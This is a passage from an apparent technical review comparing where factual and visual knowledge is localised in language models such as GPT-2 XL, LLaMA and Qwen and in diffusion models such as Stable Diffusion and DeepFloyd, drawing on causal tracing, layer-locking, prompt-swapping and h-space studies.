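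Most of that height comes from adding up layers, however. Restored one at a time, the MLPs showed only a weak peak, at layer 15, and with other combinations of corruption and score the peak was weak or absent. (The first MLP in GPT-2 is a separate case. It has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so Zhang and Nanda set it aside.)

They give two possible reasons for the extra height, both involving interactions that the made-up model leaves out. The first is that restoring a whole window also stops corrupted information from passing through it, whereas a single restored layer still has corrupted neighbours. The second is that the layers in the window may together perform a computation that none can do alone.

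In the task with John and Mary, tracing found different attention heads depending on which names the researchers corrupted. It missed at least two of the three main heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with most settings when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". What tracing finds therefore depends on what information the corruption removes. This matters for the comparison with images, because the corruption removed a subject's identity in GPT-2 XL but the attribute's own name in Stable Diffusion.

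### How many layers one fact needs

One can also look for the smallest set of layers that still gives the right answer, rather than measuring how much each layer contributes. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) did this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are both newer and larger than GPT-2 XL. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the answer "German".

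Their first operation, locking, finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. It copies the hidden state at the name's tokens after some layer into all higher layers at the same positions. Those layers can no longer develop the representation of Merkel, although the rest of the prompt can still attend to it. The end point is the lowest layer at which the state can be locked and the model still answers "German".

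The second operation, isolating, finds which layers below the end point the model needs. The researchers choose a few layers and pass the representation of Merkel directly from one to the next. The layers in between receive states from a prompt with another answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers. The search starts at the embedding, jumps to the highest layer that keeps the answer correct, and repeats from there. The resulting path is minimal, so removing any of its layers makes the answer wrong.

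They then repeated the search, allowing the path to extend past the original end point, to see whether deeper layers could perform the same function.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean end point of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
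| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean end point of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer retrieves a fact and that the common picture of facts stored in specific MLP layers is misleading. The results support the first point well, but they also show considerable concentration, since the primary path ends on average in the first quarter of the model. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the primary paths skip no layers. For a typical fact in LLaMA, the path is the first five or six layers in order.

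The method counts a layer as essential if removing it changes the model's top answer, however small the layer's contribution. In the made-up model, the logit has to rise above 0 for the correct answer to win, which takes six of the ten layers. Any six will do, so there are 210 minimal paths, and every layer in each path is essential to it. A model will therefore have several paths for each fact if many layers each contribute a little and their total is more than it needs, even without a separate backup mechanism. Real layers depend on one another's output, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that an alternative path is a second copy of the fact.

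Hochman and colleagues also tested how the models use the end point. When they overwrote the name's representation from the end point onwards with one from another prompt, the models lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so the representation at that depth is necessary. But when they kept it and replaced the name's states in all earlier layers, LLaMA still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Other tokens in the prompt evidently draw information from the name at several depths while the model is still processing it. In about half of LLaMA's primary paths, and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens. The end point is therefore unlikely to be the single place that holds the complete fact.

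The alternative paths are harder to interpret because their depth depends partly on the intervention used to find them. When the researchers fed the skipped layers a copy of the latest representation of the name instead of states from another prompt, the primary paths hardly changed, with LLaMA's mean end point moving from 4.61 to 4.65. But its alternative paths ended much deeper, at 17.73 instead of 13.93. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether a model ever uses these paths in a normal run. Their search tries only a few of the possible combinations of layers, so it may miss many paths. In about a third of prompts, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one produced another path that worked.

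### Attention in the early layers

In GPT-2 XL, factual recall also depended on the type of component, since MLPs mattered more than attention at the last subject token. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested whether this holds in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could complete. The DeepSeek models are further-trained versions of Qwen and LLaMA models, so they are not an independent family, and most behaved much like the model they came from.

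In the restoration experiment, GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar effect of early MLPs at the last subject token. Qwen and the DeepSeek models based on it showed a strong effect of early attention. To measure concentration, the researchers computed a Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists use for income inequality, over the average indirect effects of a model's $L$ layers:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lvert \text{AIE}_i - \text{AIE}_j \rvert}{2L \sum_i \text{AIE}_i}$$

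It is 0 when all layers have the same effect and close to 1 when one layer has all of it. For the made-up model with ten equal layers out of 48, it is 0.79, and for one decisive layer it would be 0.98. In the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, while GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had more even effects in both attention and MLPs. By this measure, GPT-2 XL is one of the less concentrated models. (The paper mentions no window for the restorations, though, and a window would smooth the differences between layers.)

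A knockout experiment gave similar results. The researchers zeroed the output of either attention or the MLPs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This count dropped sharply when early MLPs were blocked in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and when early attention was blocked in the Qwen-based models.

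A third experiment had a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean hidden state while holding either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | MLPs held corrupted | Attention held corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
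| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

Even in Qwen, recall in this test depends heavily on the MLPs and barely on attention. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the test, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They trust the knockout more.

Another reading is that early attention assembles the name at its last token, and the MLPs then use it to look up facts. Restoring the attention output would repair the name, and blocking it would leave the MLPs without a name to look up. But restoring a clean hidden state would supply the assembled name, so only the MLPs would still matter.

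One of the paper's own checks is hard to reconcile with this reading. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration with single-token subjects, so that attention had no other parts of the name to gather, and early attention still had a strong effect in Qwen. Attention at that position may simply pass on a cleaner copy of the noised token. Park and Jo, who also traced a Qwen model, describe its early attention effect as secondary and its early MLPs as the primary site.

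MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, the tokeniser and vocabulary size do not explain which models rely on early attention. Some models also differ from others in their family. GPT-2 Large showed an attention effect in the restoration experiment, and LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout experiment. This matters for the comparison with diffusion models because language models already differ among themselves in which component tracing identifies, even though they all take in the prompt and generate text in the same way. Of the five explanations considered in this report, only measurement might account for that difference.

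### Sums and compensation

After processing the subject, the model has to move the right property to the end of the prompt, and this step is spread over more components. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this step in Pythia-2.8B with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each component at the final position adds to the logits of different answers.

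When a prompt is about which country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of related words, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attend to the words "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, with no preference for Italy. Some heads do both, and MLPs at the final position also raise the logits of countries in general. Most of these contributions would be too weak or too unspecific to produce the answer alone, but "Italy" is the answer they have in common. Heads that attend to the subject can even raise the logits of irrelevant properties. For example, one still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

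This is a more realistic version of the made-up model, because the contributions differ in content as well as size. But Chughtai and colleagues studied only the last step of recall, and they accept that early MLPs first add facts to the representation of the subject.

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with output from unrelated prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often increased its support for the right answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The replacements were made only at the final token,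 so they provide little evidence about whether the model compensates as well for losses in early layers at the subject.

Layers also react to one another in undisturbed runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including LLaMA 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the layer below had added. The cosine similarity between the vectors from adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The tendency was strongest in the first two thirds of the model and developed during training. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed in response.

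If this also holds during tracing, restoring one layer in LLaMA or Qwen causes the next layer to cancel part of the effect, while restoring a window fixes both layers at mutually consistent values. Single-layer traces would then understate each layer's role for a reason unrelated to the sigmoid. GPT-2 did not show this tendency, so the tendency can't explain why single MLPs have so little effect in that model.

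### What is left when the unit is a single layer

These results weaken the claim that facts have a precise location, but several studies still find that models process the subject early. Zhang and Nanda found a weak peak at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL even without a window. Hochman and colleagues used locking, which involves no windows, noise or probabilities, and found that LLaMA and Qwen usually finish processing the subject early. Choe and colleagues disagree with the earlier work about which component matters most in Qwen, but they also found the effect in the early layers at the last subject token. Because the effect appears under such different methods, it is unlikely to be purely an artefact of noise or ten-layer windows.

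The depth that counts as "early" varies, though. The peak in GPT-2 XL is about a third of the way up, while the average primary path ends after about a seventh of LLaMA's layers and a little over a fifth of Qwen's. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a path ends where the subject needs no more processing, and a peak is where restoration has the most effect.

Measured layer by layer, factual recall in language models is concentrated in a group of nearby layers. In LLaMA and Qwen, recalling a fact usually takes about five to seven layers near the bottom of the model, at the tokens of the subject. No single layer stands out by much in GPT-2 XL, and the prominence of the last subject token depends on the score used. Recall is still far from uniform across layers. Researchers can freeze the subject tokens after the fifth or sixth of LLaMA's 32 layers and still get the right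 answer, which would not be possible if recall used every layer equally.

Measurement therefore explains part of the contrast. Without the window, GPT-2 XL looks less localised, but every effect is also small. This is closer to the result for DeepFloyd, where no single layer had a strong effect, than to the result for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where many single layers restored the attribute without a window. If a difference in procedure produced those strong effects, the more likely cause is that each restoration covered a much larger share of the run in Stable Diffusion.

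## Text conditioning: what happens when only some layers see the prompt

One explanation for the contrast is that GPT receives its prompt once, while the UNet receives it at many layers and at every denoising step. Researchers have tested how much this matters with prompt swapping, which gives some layers of an image generator a different caption from the rest.

### One entrance or many

In GPT, the damage from the noisy words "Space Needle" starts at those two token positions, rises through the layers, and spreads through attention to later positions. Suppose the experimenter restores the hidden state at "Needle" after layer 15. The model then computes every higher-layer state at that position from the restored one, and attention uses those states to move information to the end of the prompt. One repair therefore changes what all the higher layers receive from the position that matters most.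 Some damage remains, because "Space" is still noisy and the words "is in downtown" have already taken in bad information in the lower layers.

In the UNet, the damaged caption feeds directly into all 16 cross-attention layers. Over 50 denoising steps, it enters at 16 × 50 = 800 points, and restoring one layer at every step repairs 50 of them.

This is a simple reason why Basu and colleagues usually failed to recover an image by restoring a single cross-attention layer. It does not explain why restoring one residual, self-attention or feed-forward layer often succeeded. The later cross-attention layers still received the damaged caption in those cases, which should have made restoration harder. One possible reason it didn't is that noise on the words "van gogh" removes the request for that style without adding a different one, so the later cross-attention layers may do little to counteract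 the restored style.

GPT is not strictly serial either, because later tokens can attend to the subject at any layer. Hochman and colleagues found that LLaMA often failed when they replaced the subject's states in the early layers only. The difference is that the UNet has a fixed copy of the caption outside the network, which restoring an activation inside the network cannot repair.

### Swapping the caption in a few layers

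*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* introduced LocoGen, a form of prompt swapping that uses pairs of captions. The first caption contains an attribute, as in "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and the second lacks it, as in "a painting". LocoGen gives $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers the encoding of the second caption at every step, and gives all other layers the encoding of the first. It starts from the same initial noise as an image generated with the first caption in every layer. If Van Gogh's style disappears, the UNet needed the words "Van Gogh" at those $m$ layers.

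The researchers repeat this for every possible starting layer $j$ and average the CLIP scores over $N$ caption pairs:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIP}\big(T_i,\, I_i^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the original caption and $I_i^{(j)}$ is the image produced when layers $j$ to $j+m-1$ receive the replacement. For styles and objects, the best window is the one with the lowest score, because a low score means the attribute has gone. For facts, the best window is the one whose image scores highest against the replacement caption. If the original caption is "The President of the United States" and the replacement is "Joe Biden", the test is whether Biden appears.

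LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which keeps the search small. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 windows of five, compared with about 12 million ways of choosing any five. However, LocoGen cannot find two distant layers that work together, and its results are not evidence that the layers that matter are adjacent, because the search assumes this.

To find the smallest $m$ that works, the researchers started at layer 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and widened the window one layer at a time. The CLIP score for Van Gogh's style stopped falling after two layers. For the other models, they searched near the same fraction of the total number of layers.

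| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 from layer 8 | 2 from layer 6 | 2 from layer 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 from layer 8 | 2 from layer 6 | 2 from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 2 or 3 from layer 8 | 3 from layer 8 | 3 from layer 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3 from layer 45 | 5 from layer 15 | 3 or 5 from layer 45 |
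| DeepFloyd | 22 | 3 from layer 12 (Van Gogh) or 16 (Monet) | not given | 3 from layer 12 (US president) or 6 (British monarch) |

(Where the table gives two window sizes, the paper is inconsistent. Its appendix also gives a single size of five for SD-XL.)

The paper appears to number Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention layers from 1, since it counts nine from layer 8 through the last. In that case, layer 6 is the last one in the down-blocks, layer 7 is the one in the mid-block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two in the up-blocks. All four are in or next to the middle of the UNet, where the image grid is coarsest.

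OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. Its locations match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the paper suggests that they depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from weights that already have these locations and may leave them in place. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar UNet but a different text encoder. In that model, the location for objects moved from layer 6 to layer 8.

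In DeepFloyd, unlike the other models, where knowledge is located depends on the prompt as well as the attribute. The words "Van Gogh" matter most from layer 12 and "Monet" from layer 16. This evidence covers two painters and two political offices, which is too little to establish how widely the location varies.

The swaps also change the images less completely than the table may suggest. Five people compared 132 pairs of images, each with one image from the normal model and one made with the swap, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports a success rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1 as a success.

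| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

Raters mostly judged the style changes to be partial. They saw only swaps in the layers that LocoGen had selected, so the CLIP scores are the only evidence that other layers matter less.

Guidance probably makes the swaps more effective, because a swap changes only the prediction made with the caption, and the sampler amplifies that change. Basu and colleagues restored layers in both predictions, so their method differs from swapping in strength as well as in what it tests.

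In the selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers also ranked the 1,280 neurons in the key and value vectors by how differently they responded to captions with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 visibly weakened the artist's style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, so these neurons probably serve other content too.

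### Few entrances, many carriers

Restoration experiments showed knowledge about style and objects spread across the UNet, while swapping experiments showed it in only a few layers. A hypothetical UNet with made-up numbers illustrates how both results can hold for the same network.

The invented UNet has 16 cross-attention layers, each followed by a residual layer whose output is the whole main stream. Only cross-attention layers 7, 8 and 9 add Van Gogh's style, one unit each, if they receive his name. The style is visible in the image if at least two units reach the end.

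| Intervention | Units at the end | Style visible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean caption | 3 | yes |
| Damaged caption | 0 | no |
| Damaged caption, cross-attention layer 7, 8 or 9 restored | 1 | no |
| Damaged caption, main stream restored after layer 8 | 2 | yes |
| Damaged caption, main stream restored after layer 9 or any later layer | 3 | yes |
| Clean caption, one of layers 7, 8 and 9 swapped | 2 | yes |
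| Clean caption, layers 7 and 8 or layers 8 and 9 swapped | 1 | no |
| Clean caption, any other two neighbours swapped | 2 or 3 | yes |

Restoring any one of nine residual layers can bring the style back, but restoring any single cross-attention layer cannot. Swapping identifies a window of two around layer 8. The style enters at three layers, and every layer above them carries it. After the first denoising step, the latent also contains the style, so the layers below layer 7 carry it too, and restoring one of them can bring the style back.

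Restoration tests whether a layer's activations are sufficient to bring the style back, so it identifies any layer that carries enough of the style. The removal form of swapping tests whether the caption is necessary at a layer, which rules out layers that only pass the style along.

If all 16 cross-attention layers in the invented UNet instead added one unit each, and one unit were enough to produce the style, restoring any one layer would bring the style back. Swapping two would leave 14 units, so nothing visible would change. The style would count as distributed under both methods. Stable Diffusion would look like this if it used the caption equally at all 16 depths where it receives it.

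The experiments fit the first version better. Restoring a single cross-attention layer mostly fails, and swapping two changes the image. The caption is available at every depth, but the UNet seems to rely mainly on a few layers for a given attribute. This counts against the simplest conditioning explanation, that knowledge disperses because the prompt enters many times. Repeated entry helps explain why restoring one cross-attention layer does so little, but the many causal layers elsewhere are more likely to be carriers.

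The evidence for localisation is that swapping some windows of layers has much more effect than swapping others. Finding one window that works is not enough. If all 16 layers each added one unit and the style needed 15, swapping any two would remove the style, even though every layer contributed equally.

Two tests could refute this account. The first would restore all of LocoGen's layers together, with the caption damaged everywhere else. If the attribute doesn't return, the caption enters more broadly than LocoGen indicates. The second would give LocoGen's layers the neutral caption and then restore a residual layer above them from a normal run. If the style doesn't return, that layer is not a carrier. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports neither test, but it does report that only about 5% of layers in SD-XL were causal under restoration, so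 not every UNet has many carriers.

### Different captions for different layers

The account predicts that a few layers should be enough to insert new content. Several other studies have tested something close to this.

*P+* (2023) divided Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers into those at low resolution (coarse) and those at high resolution (fine). When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. When the captions were swapped, it drew a green cube. In both cases, the image took its shape from the coarse layers' caption and its colour from the fine layers' caption. Both groups received a shape and a colour, so the difference lies in how they use the caption. This is an informal demonstration with one pair of captions, but it requires no search and no CLIP threshold.

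The lizard experiment agrees only loosely with LocoGen. In both, the subject depends on different layers from the appearance. But LocoGen places painting style in the coarse layers near the middle of the UNet, whereas colour in the lizard experiment came from the fine layers. This may be because colour and brushwork enter at different layers.

Fine-tuning gives related evidence that layers differ in what they contribute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. Frenkel and colleagues used it in their method B-LoRA to separate a picture's content from its style. According to *UnZipLoRA* (2024), they showed that some blocks of SD-XL's UNet are more responsible for content and others for style. *UnZipLoRA* also found this division too coarse, because B-LoRA could not recover a subject's plain appearance from a stylised image. Using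 more blocks, and dividing the up-blocks more finely, gave more accurate details. A sharp boundary between content and style layers is therefore an approximation.

The most complete insertion test concerns written words in images, such as the text on a street sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used pairs of captions that differed in one word, such as two captions that begin "A sign that says" and end with different words. They generated an image from the first caption but gave one cross-attention layer the keys and values from the second. They then used software to read the text in the image and scored how well the characters it found matched each word.

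Staniszewski and colleagues tested each layer individually rather than in windows of adjacent layers, which could have enlarged the effect. Three of SD-XL's 70 layers responded strongly (55, 56 and 57), as did one of DeepFloyd's 22 (layer 17) and one of the 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a UNet. The effects were more spread out in SD-XL than in the other two models. They suggest that this may be because SD-XL has more cross-attention layers and is the worst of the three at rendering text.

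They then gave the new word to the selected layers only. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and unrelated words still score above 0 because they share letters.

| | SD-XL | DeepFloyd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No swap: match with the original word | 0.354 | 0.554 |
| No swap: match with the new word | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Swap: match with the original word | 0.194 | 0.260 |
| Swap: match with the new word | 0.324 | 0.475 |

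The original word fell to about the level of an unrelated one, so the image depends on these layers for its text. In SD-XL, the new word gained 0.118. An ordinary caption raises its own word 0.148 above an unrelated one, so the three layers produced about 80% of the whole network's effect. DeepFloyd's single layer produced about 75%. These few layers are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the caption to control which words appear in the image.

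The selected layers also use little of the prompt besides the word to be written. When Staniszewski and colleagues gave these layers a caption with a different word and a different scene, the new word appeared but the background stayed close to the original. In SD-XL, the CLIP score between the image and the original scene fell only from 0.732 to 0.724.

LocoGen had found that the layers where DeepFloyd takes in information from the prompt vary from prompt to prompt. For written words, however, a single layer stood out on average over many prompts. DeepFloyd can therefore take in one kind of content at a stable location, even if the locations for painters and politicians vary.

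Staniszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned SD-XL with LoRA on about 74,000 images containing text. Tuning all the cross-attention layers improved the text faster at first, but after 20 epochs (passes through the training images) the model's images had become much less varied. Tuning only the three selected layers improved the text steadily with little loss of variety. When the researchers then inserted new words through those layers, the match on simple sign captions was 0.43, up from 0.34 before tuning, but on more elaborate captions it rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. The three layers are a good place to improve text rendering, though training can add an ability to layers that lacked it.

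(Prompt swapping also works outside UNets. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) used neutral captions in selected layers to suppress content in transformer-based generators such as PixArt-α and FLUX.)

### Where the caption enters and where the picture comes from

Prompt swapping can only find layers that receive text. It changes the inputs of cross-attention layers, so it cannot find a self-attention or residual layer, however much that layer contributes to the picture. If a UNet took in the words "van gogh" at two layers and produced the brushwork in twenty others, LocoGen would find the two layers that took in the words and miss the twenty that produced the brushwork.

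LocoGen's test for facts has a more specific version of this problem. It replaces "The President of the United States" with "Joe Biden", which supplies the answer. If Biden's face appears, the test shows that the selected layers can pass on his name. It does not locate the link between the office and the person, which is the kind of knowledge that causal tracing measures in GPT. That link could even be in the text encoder.

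Basu and colleagues edited the text encoder so that the words "Eiffel Tower" produced images of the Taj Mahal. Captions about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had redirected the name without removing the model's knowledge of what the tower looks like.

One way around the limitation is to study details that the caption leaves open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used captions such as "a photo of a person", which don't specify the sex, age or race that Stable Diffusion 1.5 should generate. They labelled the finished images with a separate classifier, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations to predict those labels. Probes placed after self-attention layers predicted the labels better than probes placed after cross-attention layers, and both did best near the middle of the UNet.

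A probe shows only that information is present, so Zaleska and colleagues also used the probes to find a direction for each attribute and pushed the activations along it, towards a group chosen at random for each batch of images. If the pushes work reliably, the groups should appear in balanced proportions. The table gives the distance from the target proportions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Sex | Age | Race |
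| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Pushing after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Pushing after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

If the target for sex is an even split, these distances correspond to proportions of about 90 to 10 without intervention, 76 to 24 after intervening on cross-attention, and 56 to 44 after intervening on self-attention. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines what the caption doesn't specify, by turning random cues in the initial noise into one consistent picture.

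The fine-tuning results in the same paper are less clear. Tuning self-attention layers worked better for sex (0.463 compared with 0.535), but tuning cross-attention layers worked better for age and race.

Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the UNet uses different mechanisms for stated and unstated details. For images of men, their probes distinguished those generated from "a photo of a man" from those generated from "a photo of a person" with 62% accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for other attributes ranged from 57% to 89%. But different captions should leave some trace in the activations even if the mechanism is the same. Pushing along the direction for sex also worked about as well when the direction was learned from images with explicit captions as when it was learned from images with open captions (0.087 compared with 0.089). Stated and unstated details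 therefore seem to share at least part of their representation.

Although the two methods differ, the layers they select are also close together in the network. For sex, the selected self-attention layers are the one in the mid-block and the first three in the up-blocks. LocoGen's layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are in nearly the same blocks, if its layer numbering starts at 1. Text may enter the network in the same part where self-attention determines details that the prompt doesn't specify.

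Steering SD-XL's choice of president from inside the image features took more layers than inserting a named president through cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues used the caption "a photo of the USA president", which usually gives Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, and pushed 100 images towards Obama. Using the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes, out of 70, they succeeded in 83% of cases. Using 20 random layers, they succeeded in 51%, although some of those images would presumably have shown Obama anyway. Using all 70 raised the success rate to 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. LocoGen could insert a named president through three to five cross-attention layers of the same model. The difference in layer counts and the partial success of random layers are what one would expect if the caption enters at a few layers and many others carry the forming picture.

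## Architecture: skip connections, UNets and diffusion transformers

If the caption enters Stable Diffusion mainly through a few layers, that doesn't explain why Basu and colleagues found many causal layers elsewhere in the UNet. One possible explanation is the shape of the network, which differs from GPT's plain stack of blocks.

### The argument from skip connections

Skip connections bypass the middle of the UNet, so information about the picture can reach the output by several routes and does not all have to pass through any one activation in the middle. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives this as a reason why it is unclear which part of a diffusion model to treat as its latent space. If content travels by many routes, the argument goes, many layers hold some of it, and causal tracing finds effects in many places.

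GPT also has bypasses, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and information can travel from the embedding to the top without passing through any particular MLP. Meng and colleagues still localised knowledge to a band of middle layers, and Park and Jo found an early site at the last subject token in all four transformer language models they traced. So the ability to bypass a layer is not enough to disperse knowledge.

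The bypasses in the two networks are not quite the same, though. In a transformer, information can avoid a layer's computation, but at any depth all of it is in the residual stream. In a UNet, some of it travels outside the main stream. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *All are Worth Words*, show why this matters. They built U-ViT, a transformer denoiser with long skip connections from early blocks to late ones, and tried several ways of merging the skip features $h_s$ with the main stream $h_m$. Simply adding them brought no benefit. The main stream already contains $h_s$ as one term of a sum, $h_m = h_s + r$, where $r$ is everything the blocks in between have added, so the result is only $2h_s + r$. Placing the two side by side and applying a learned projection worked best:

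$$W_1 h_m + W_2 h_s = (W_1 + W_2)\,h_s + W_1 r$$

Skip connections of this kind let a denoiser treat the early features and the later additions differently, which GPT cannot do because it has only their sum.

Skip connections don't necessarily spread the effects in a restoration experiment. U-ViT makes this easy to work out because the caption enters only once, as tokens next to the image patches at the bottom of the stack. The smallest version has 13 blocks and six skip connections, which link block 1 to block 13, block 2 to block 12, and so on. Suppose an experimenter corrupts the caption and, within one pass, restores the state of every token after a chosen block. Damaged information can then reach the output only through skip connections that start before that block and end after it.

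| State restored after block | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip connections that still carry damaged features | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Restoring any of these states would reproduce the clean prediction exactly if there were no skip connections. Skip connections make the restoration exact only at the two ends and least complete in the middle. They therefore weaken restorations and do not give any additional layer an effect. The argument works better for removal experiments, because damage to the middle does less harm if a skip connection carries another copy of the content.

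This reasoning fits DeepFloyd, where no single layer had a strong effect, better than it fits Stable Diffusion 1.4, where many did. Stable Diffusion still partly supports it, because the causal layers were densest in the up-blocks, towards the output, where fewer skip connections remain.

### What the bottleneck and the skip features carry

Several researchers have studied what information each route through a UNet carries. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) studied the features at the UNet's coarsest point, the bottleneck, and called them h-space. Using frozen models trained on pictures of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits in art, they found that shifting these features in a fixed direction changes a recognisable property of the image, such as whether a person is smiling. The same shift has a similar effect on different images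 and at different denoising steps, and a larger shift produces a larger change.

The shift only works well with an altered sampler. A deterministic sampler computes the next latent from an estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$, and the predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

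Suppose a shift in the bottleneck changes the predicted noise by $\delta$. With $\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.55$, the image term changes by $-0.74\,\delta$ and the noise term by $+0.67\,\delta$, so only $-0.07\,\delta$ is left. Kwon and colleagues avoid this cancellation by using the shifted prediction only in the image term, which makes the shift's effect on the step about ten times as large in this example. In a later paper, *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (2024), the same three researchers, Jeong, Kwon and Uh, report that a shift in both terms changes the result negligibly.

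The same cancellation applies to any intervention that changes the predicted noise, whichever layer it targets. Causal tracing normally uses the ordinary sampler, so strong edits in h-space are not evidence that restoring the bottleneck would have a larger effect in a trace than restoring other layers.

Jeong and colleagues also swapped bottleneck features between images. They took two photographs and found the starting noise from which the model would regenerate each one. They then regenerated the first photograph, but replaced the UNet's bottleneck features at each step with those from the second. The results showed the person from the second photograph with colours and background from the first. The researchers infer that the bottleneck specifies the main content, and that other aspects come from elsewhere in the network, such as the skip features.

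The swap also distorted the pictures badly. The size of an image's bottleneck features correlates with the size of its skip features, at roughly 0.3 or more and most strongly early in denoising. The correlation is about zero when the bottleneck and skip features come from different images. Blending the two bottlenecks while keeping the size of the original one reduced the distortion. The second half of the UNet evidently relies on the two routes matching, so neither is a self-contained store that an experimenter can swap independently.

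*Training-free Style Transfer Emerges from h-space in Diffusion models* (2023) describes a cleaner division, in which h-space contains the content and the skip connections convey the style. The photograph experiment does not establish this, because it kept the first photograph's starting noise and the noise term of each sampling step as well as its skip features, and the colours could have come from any of these.

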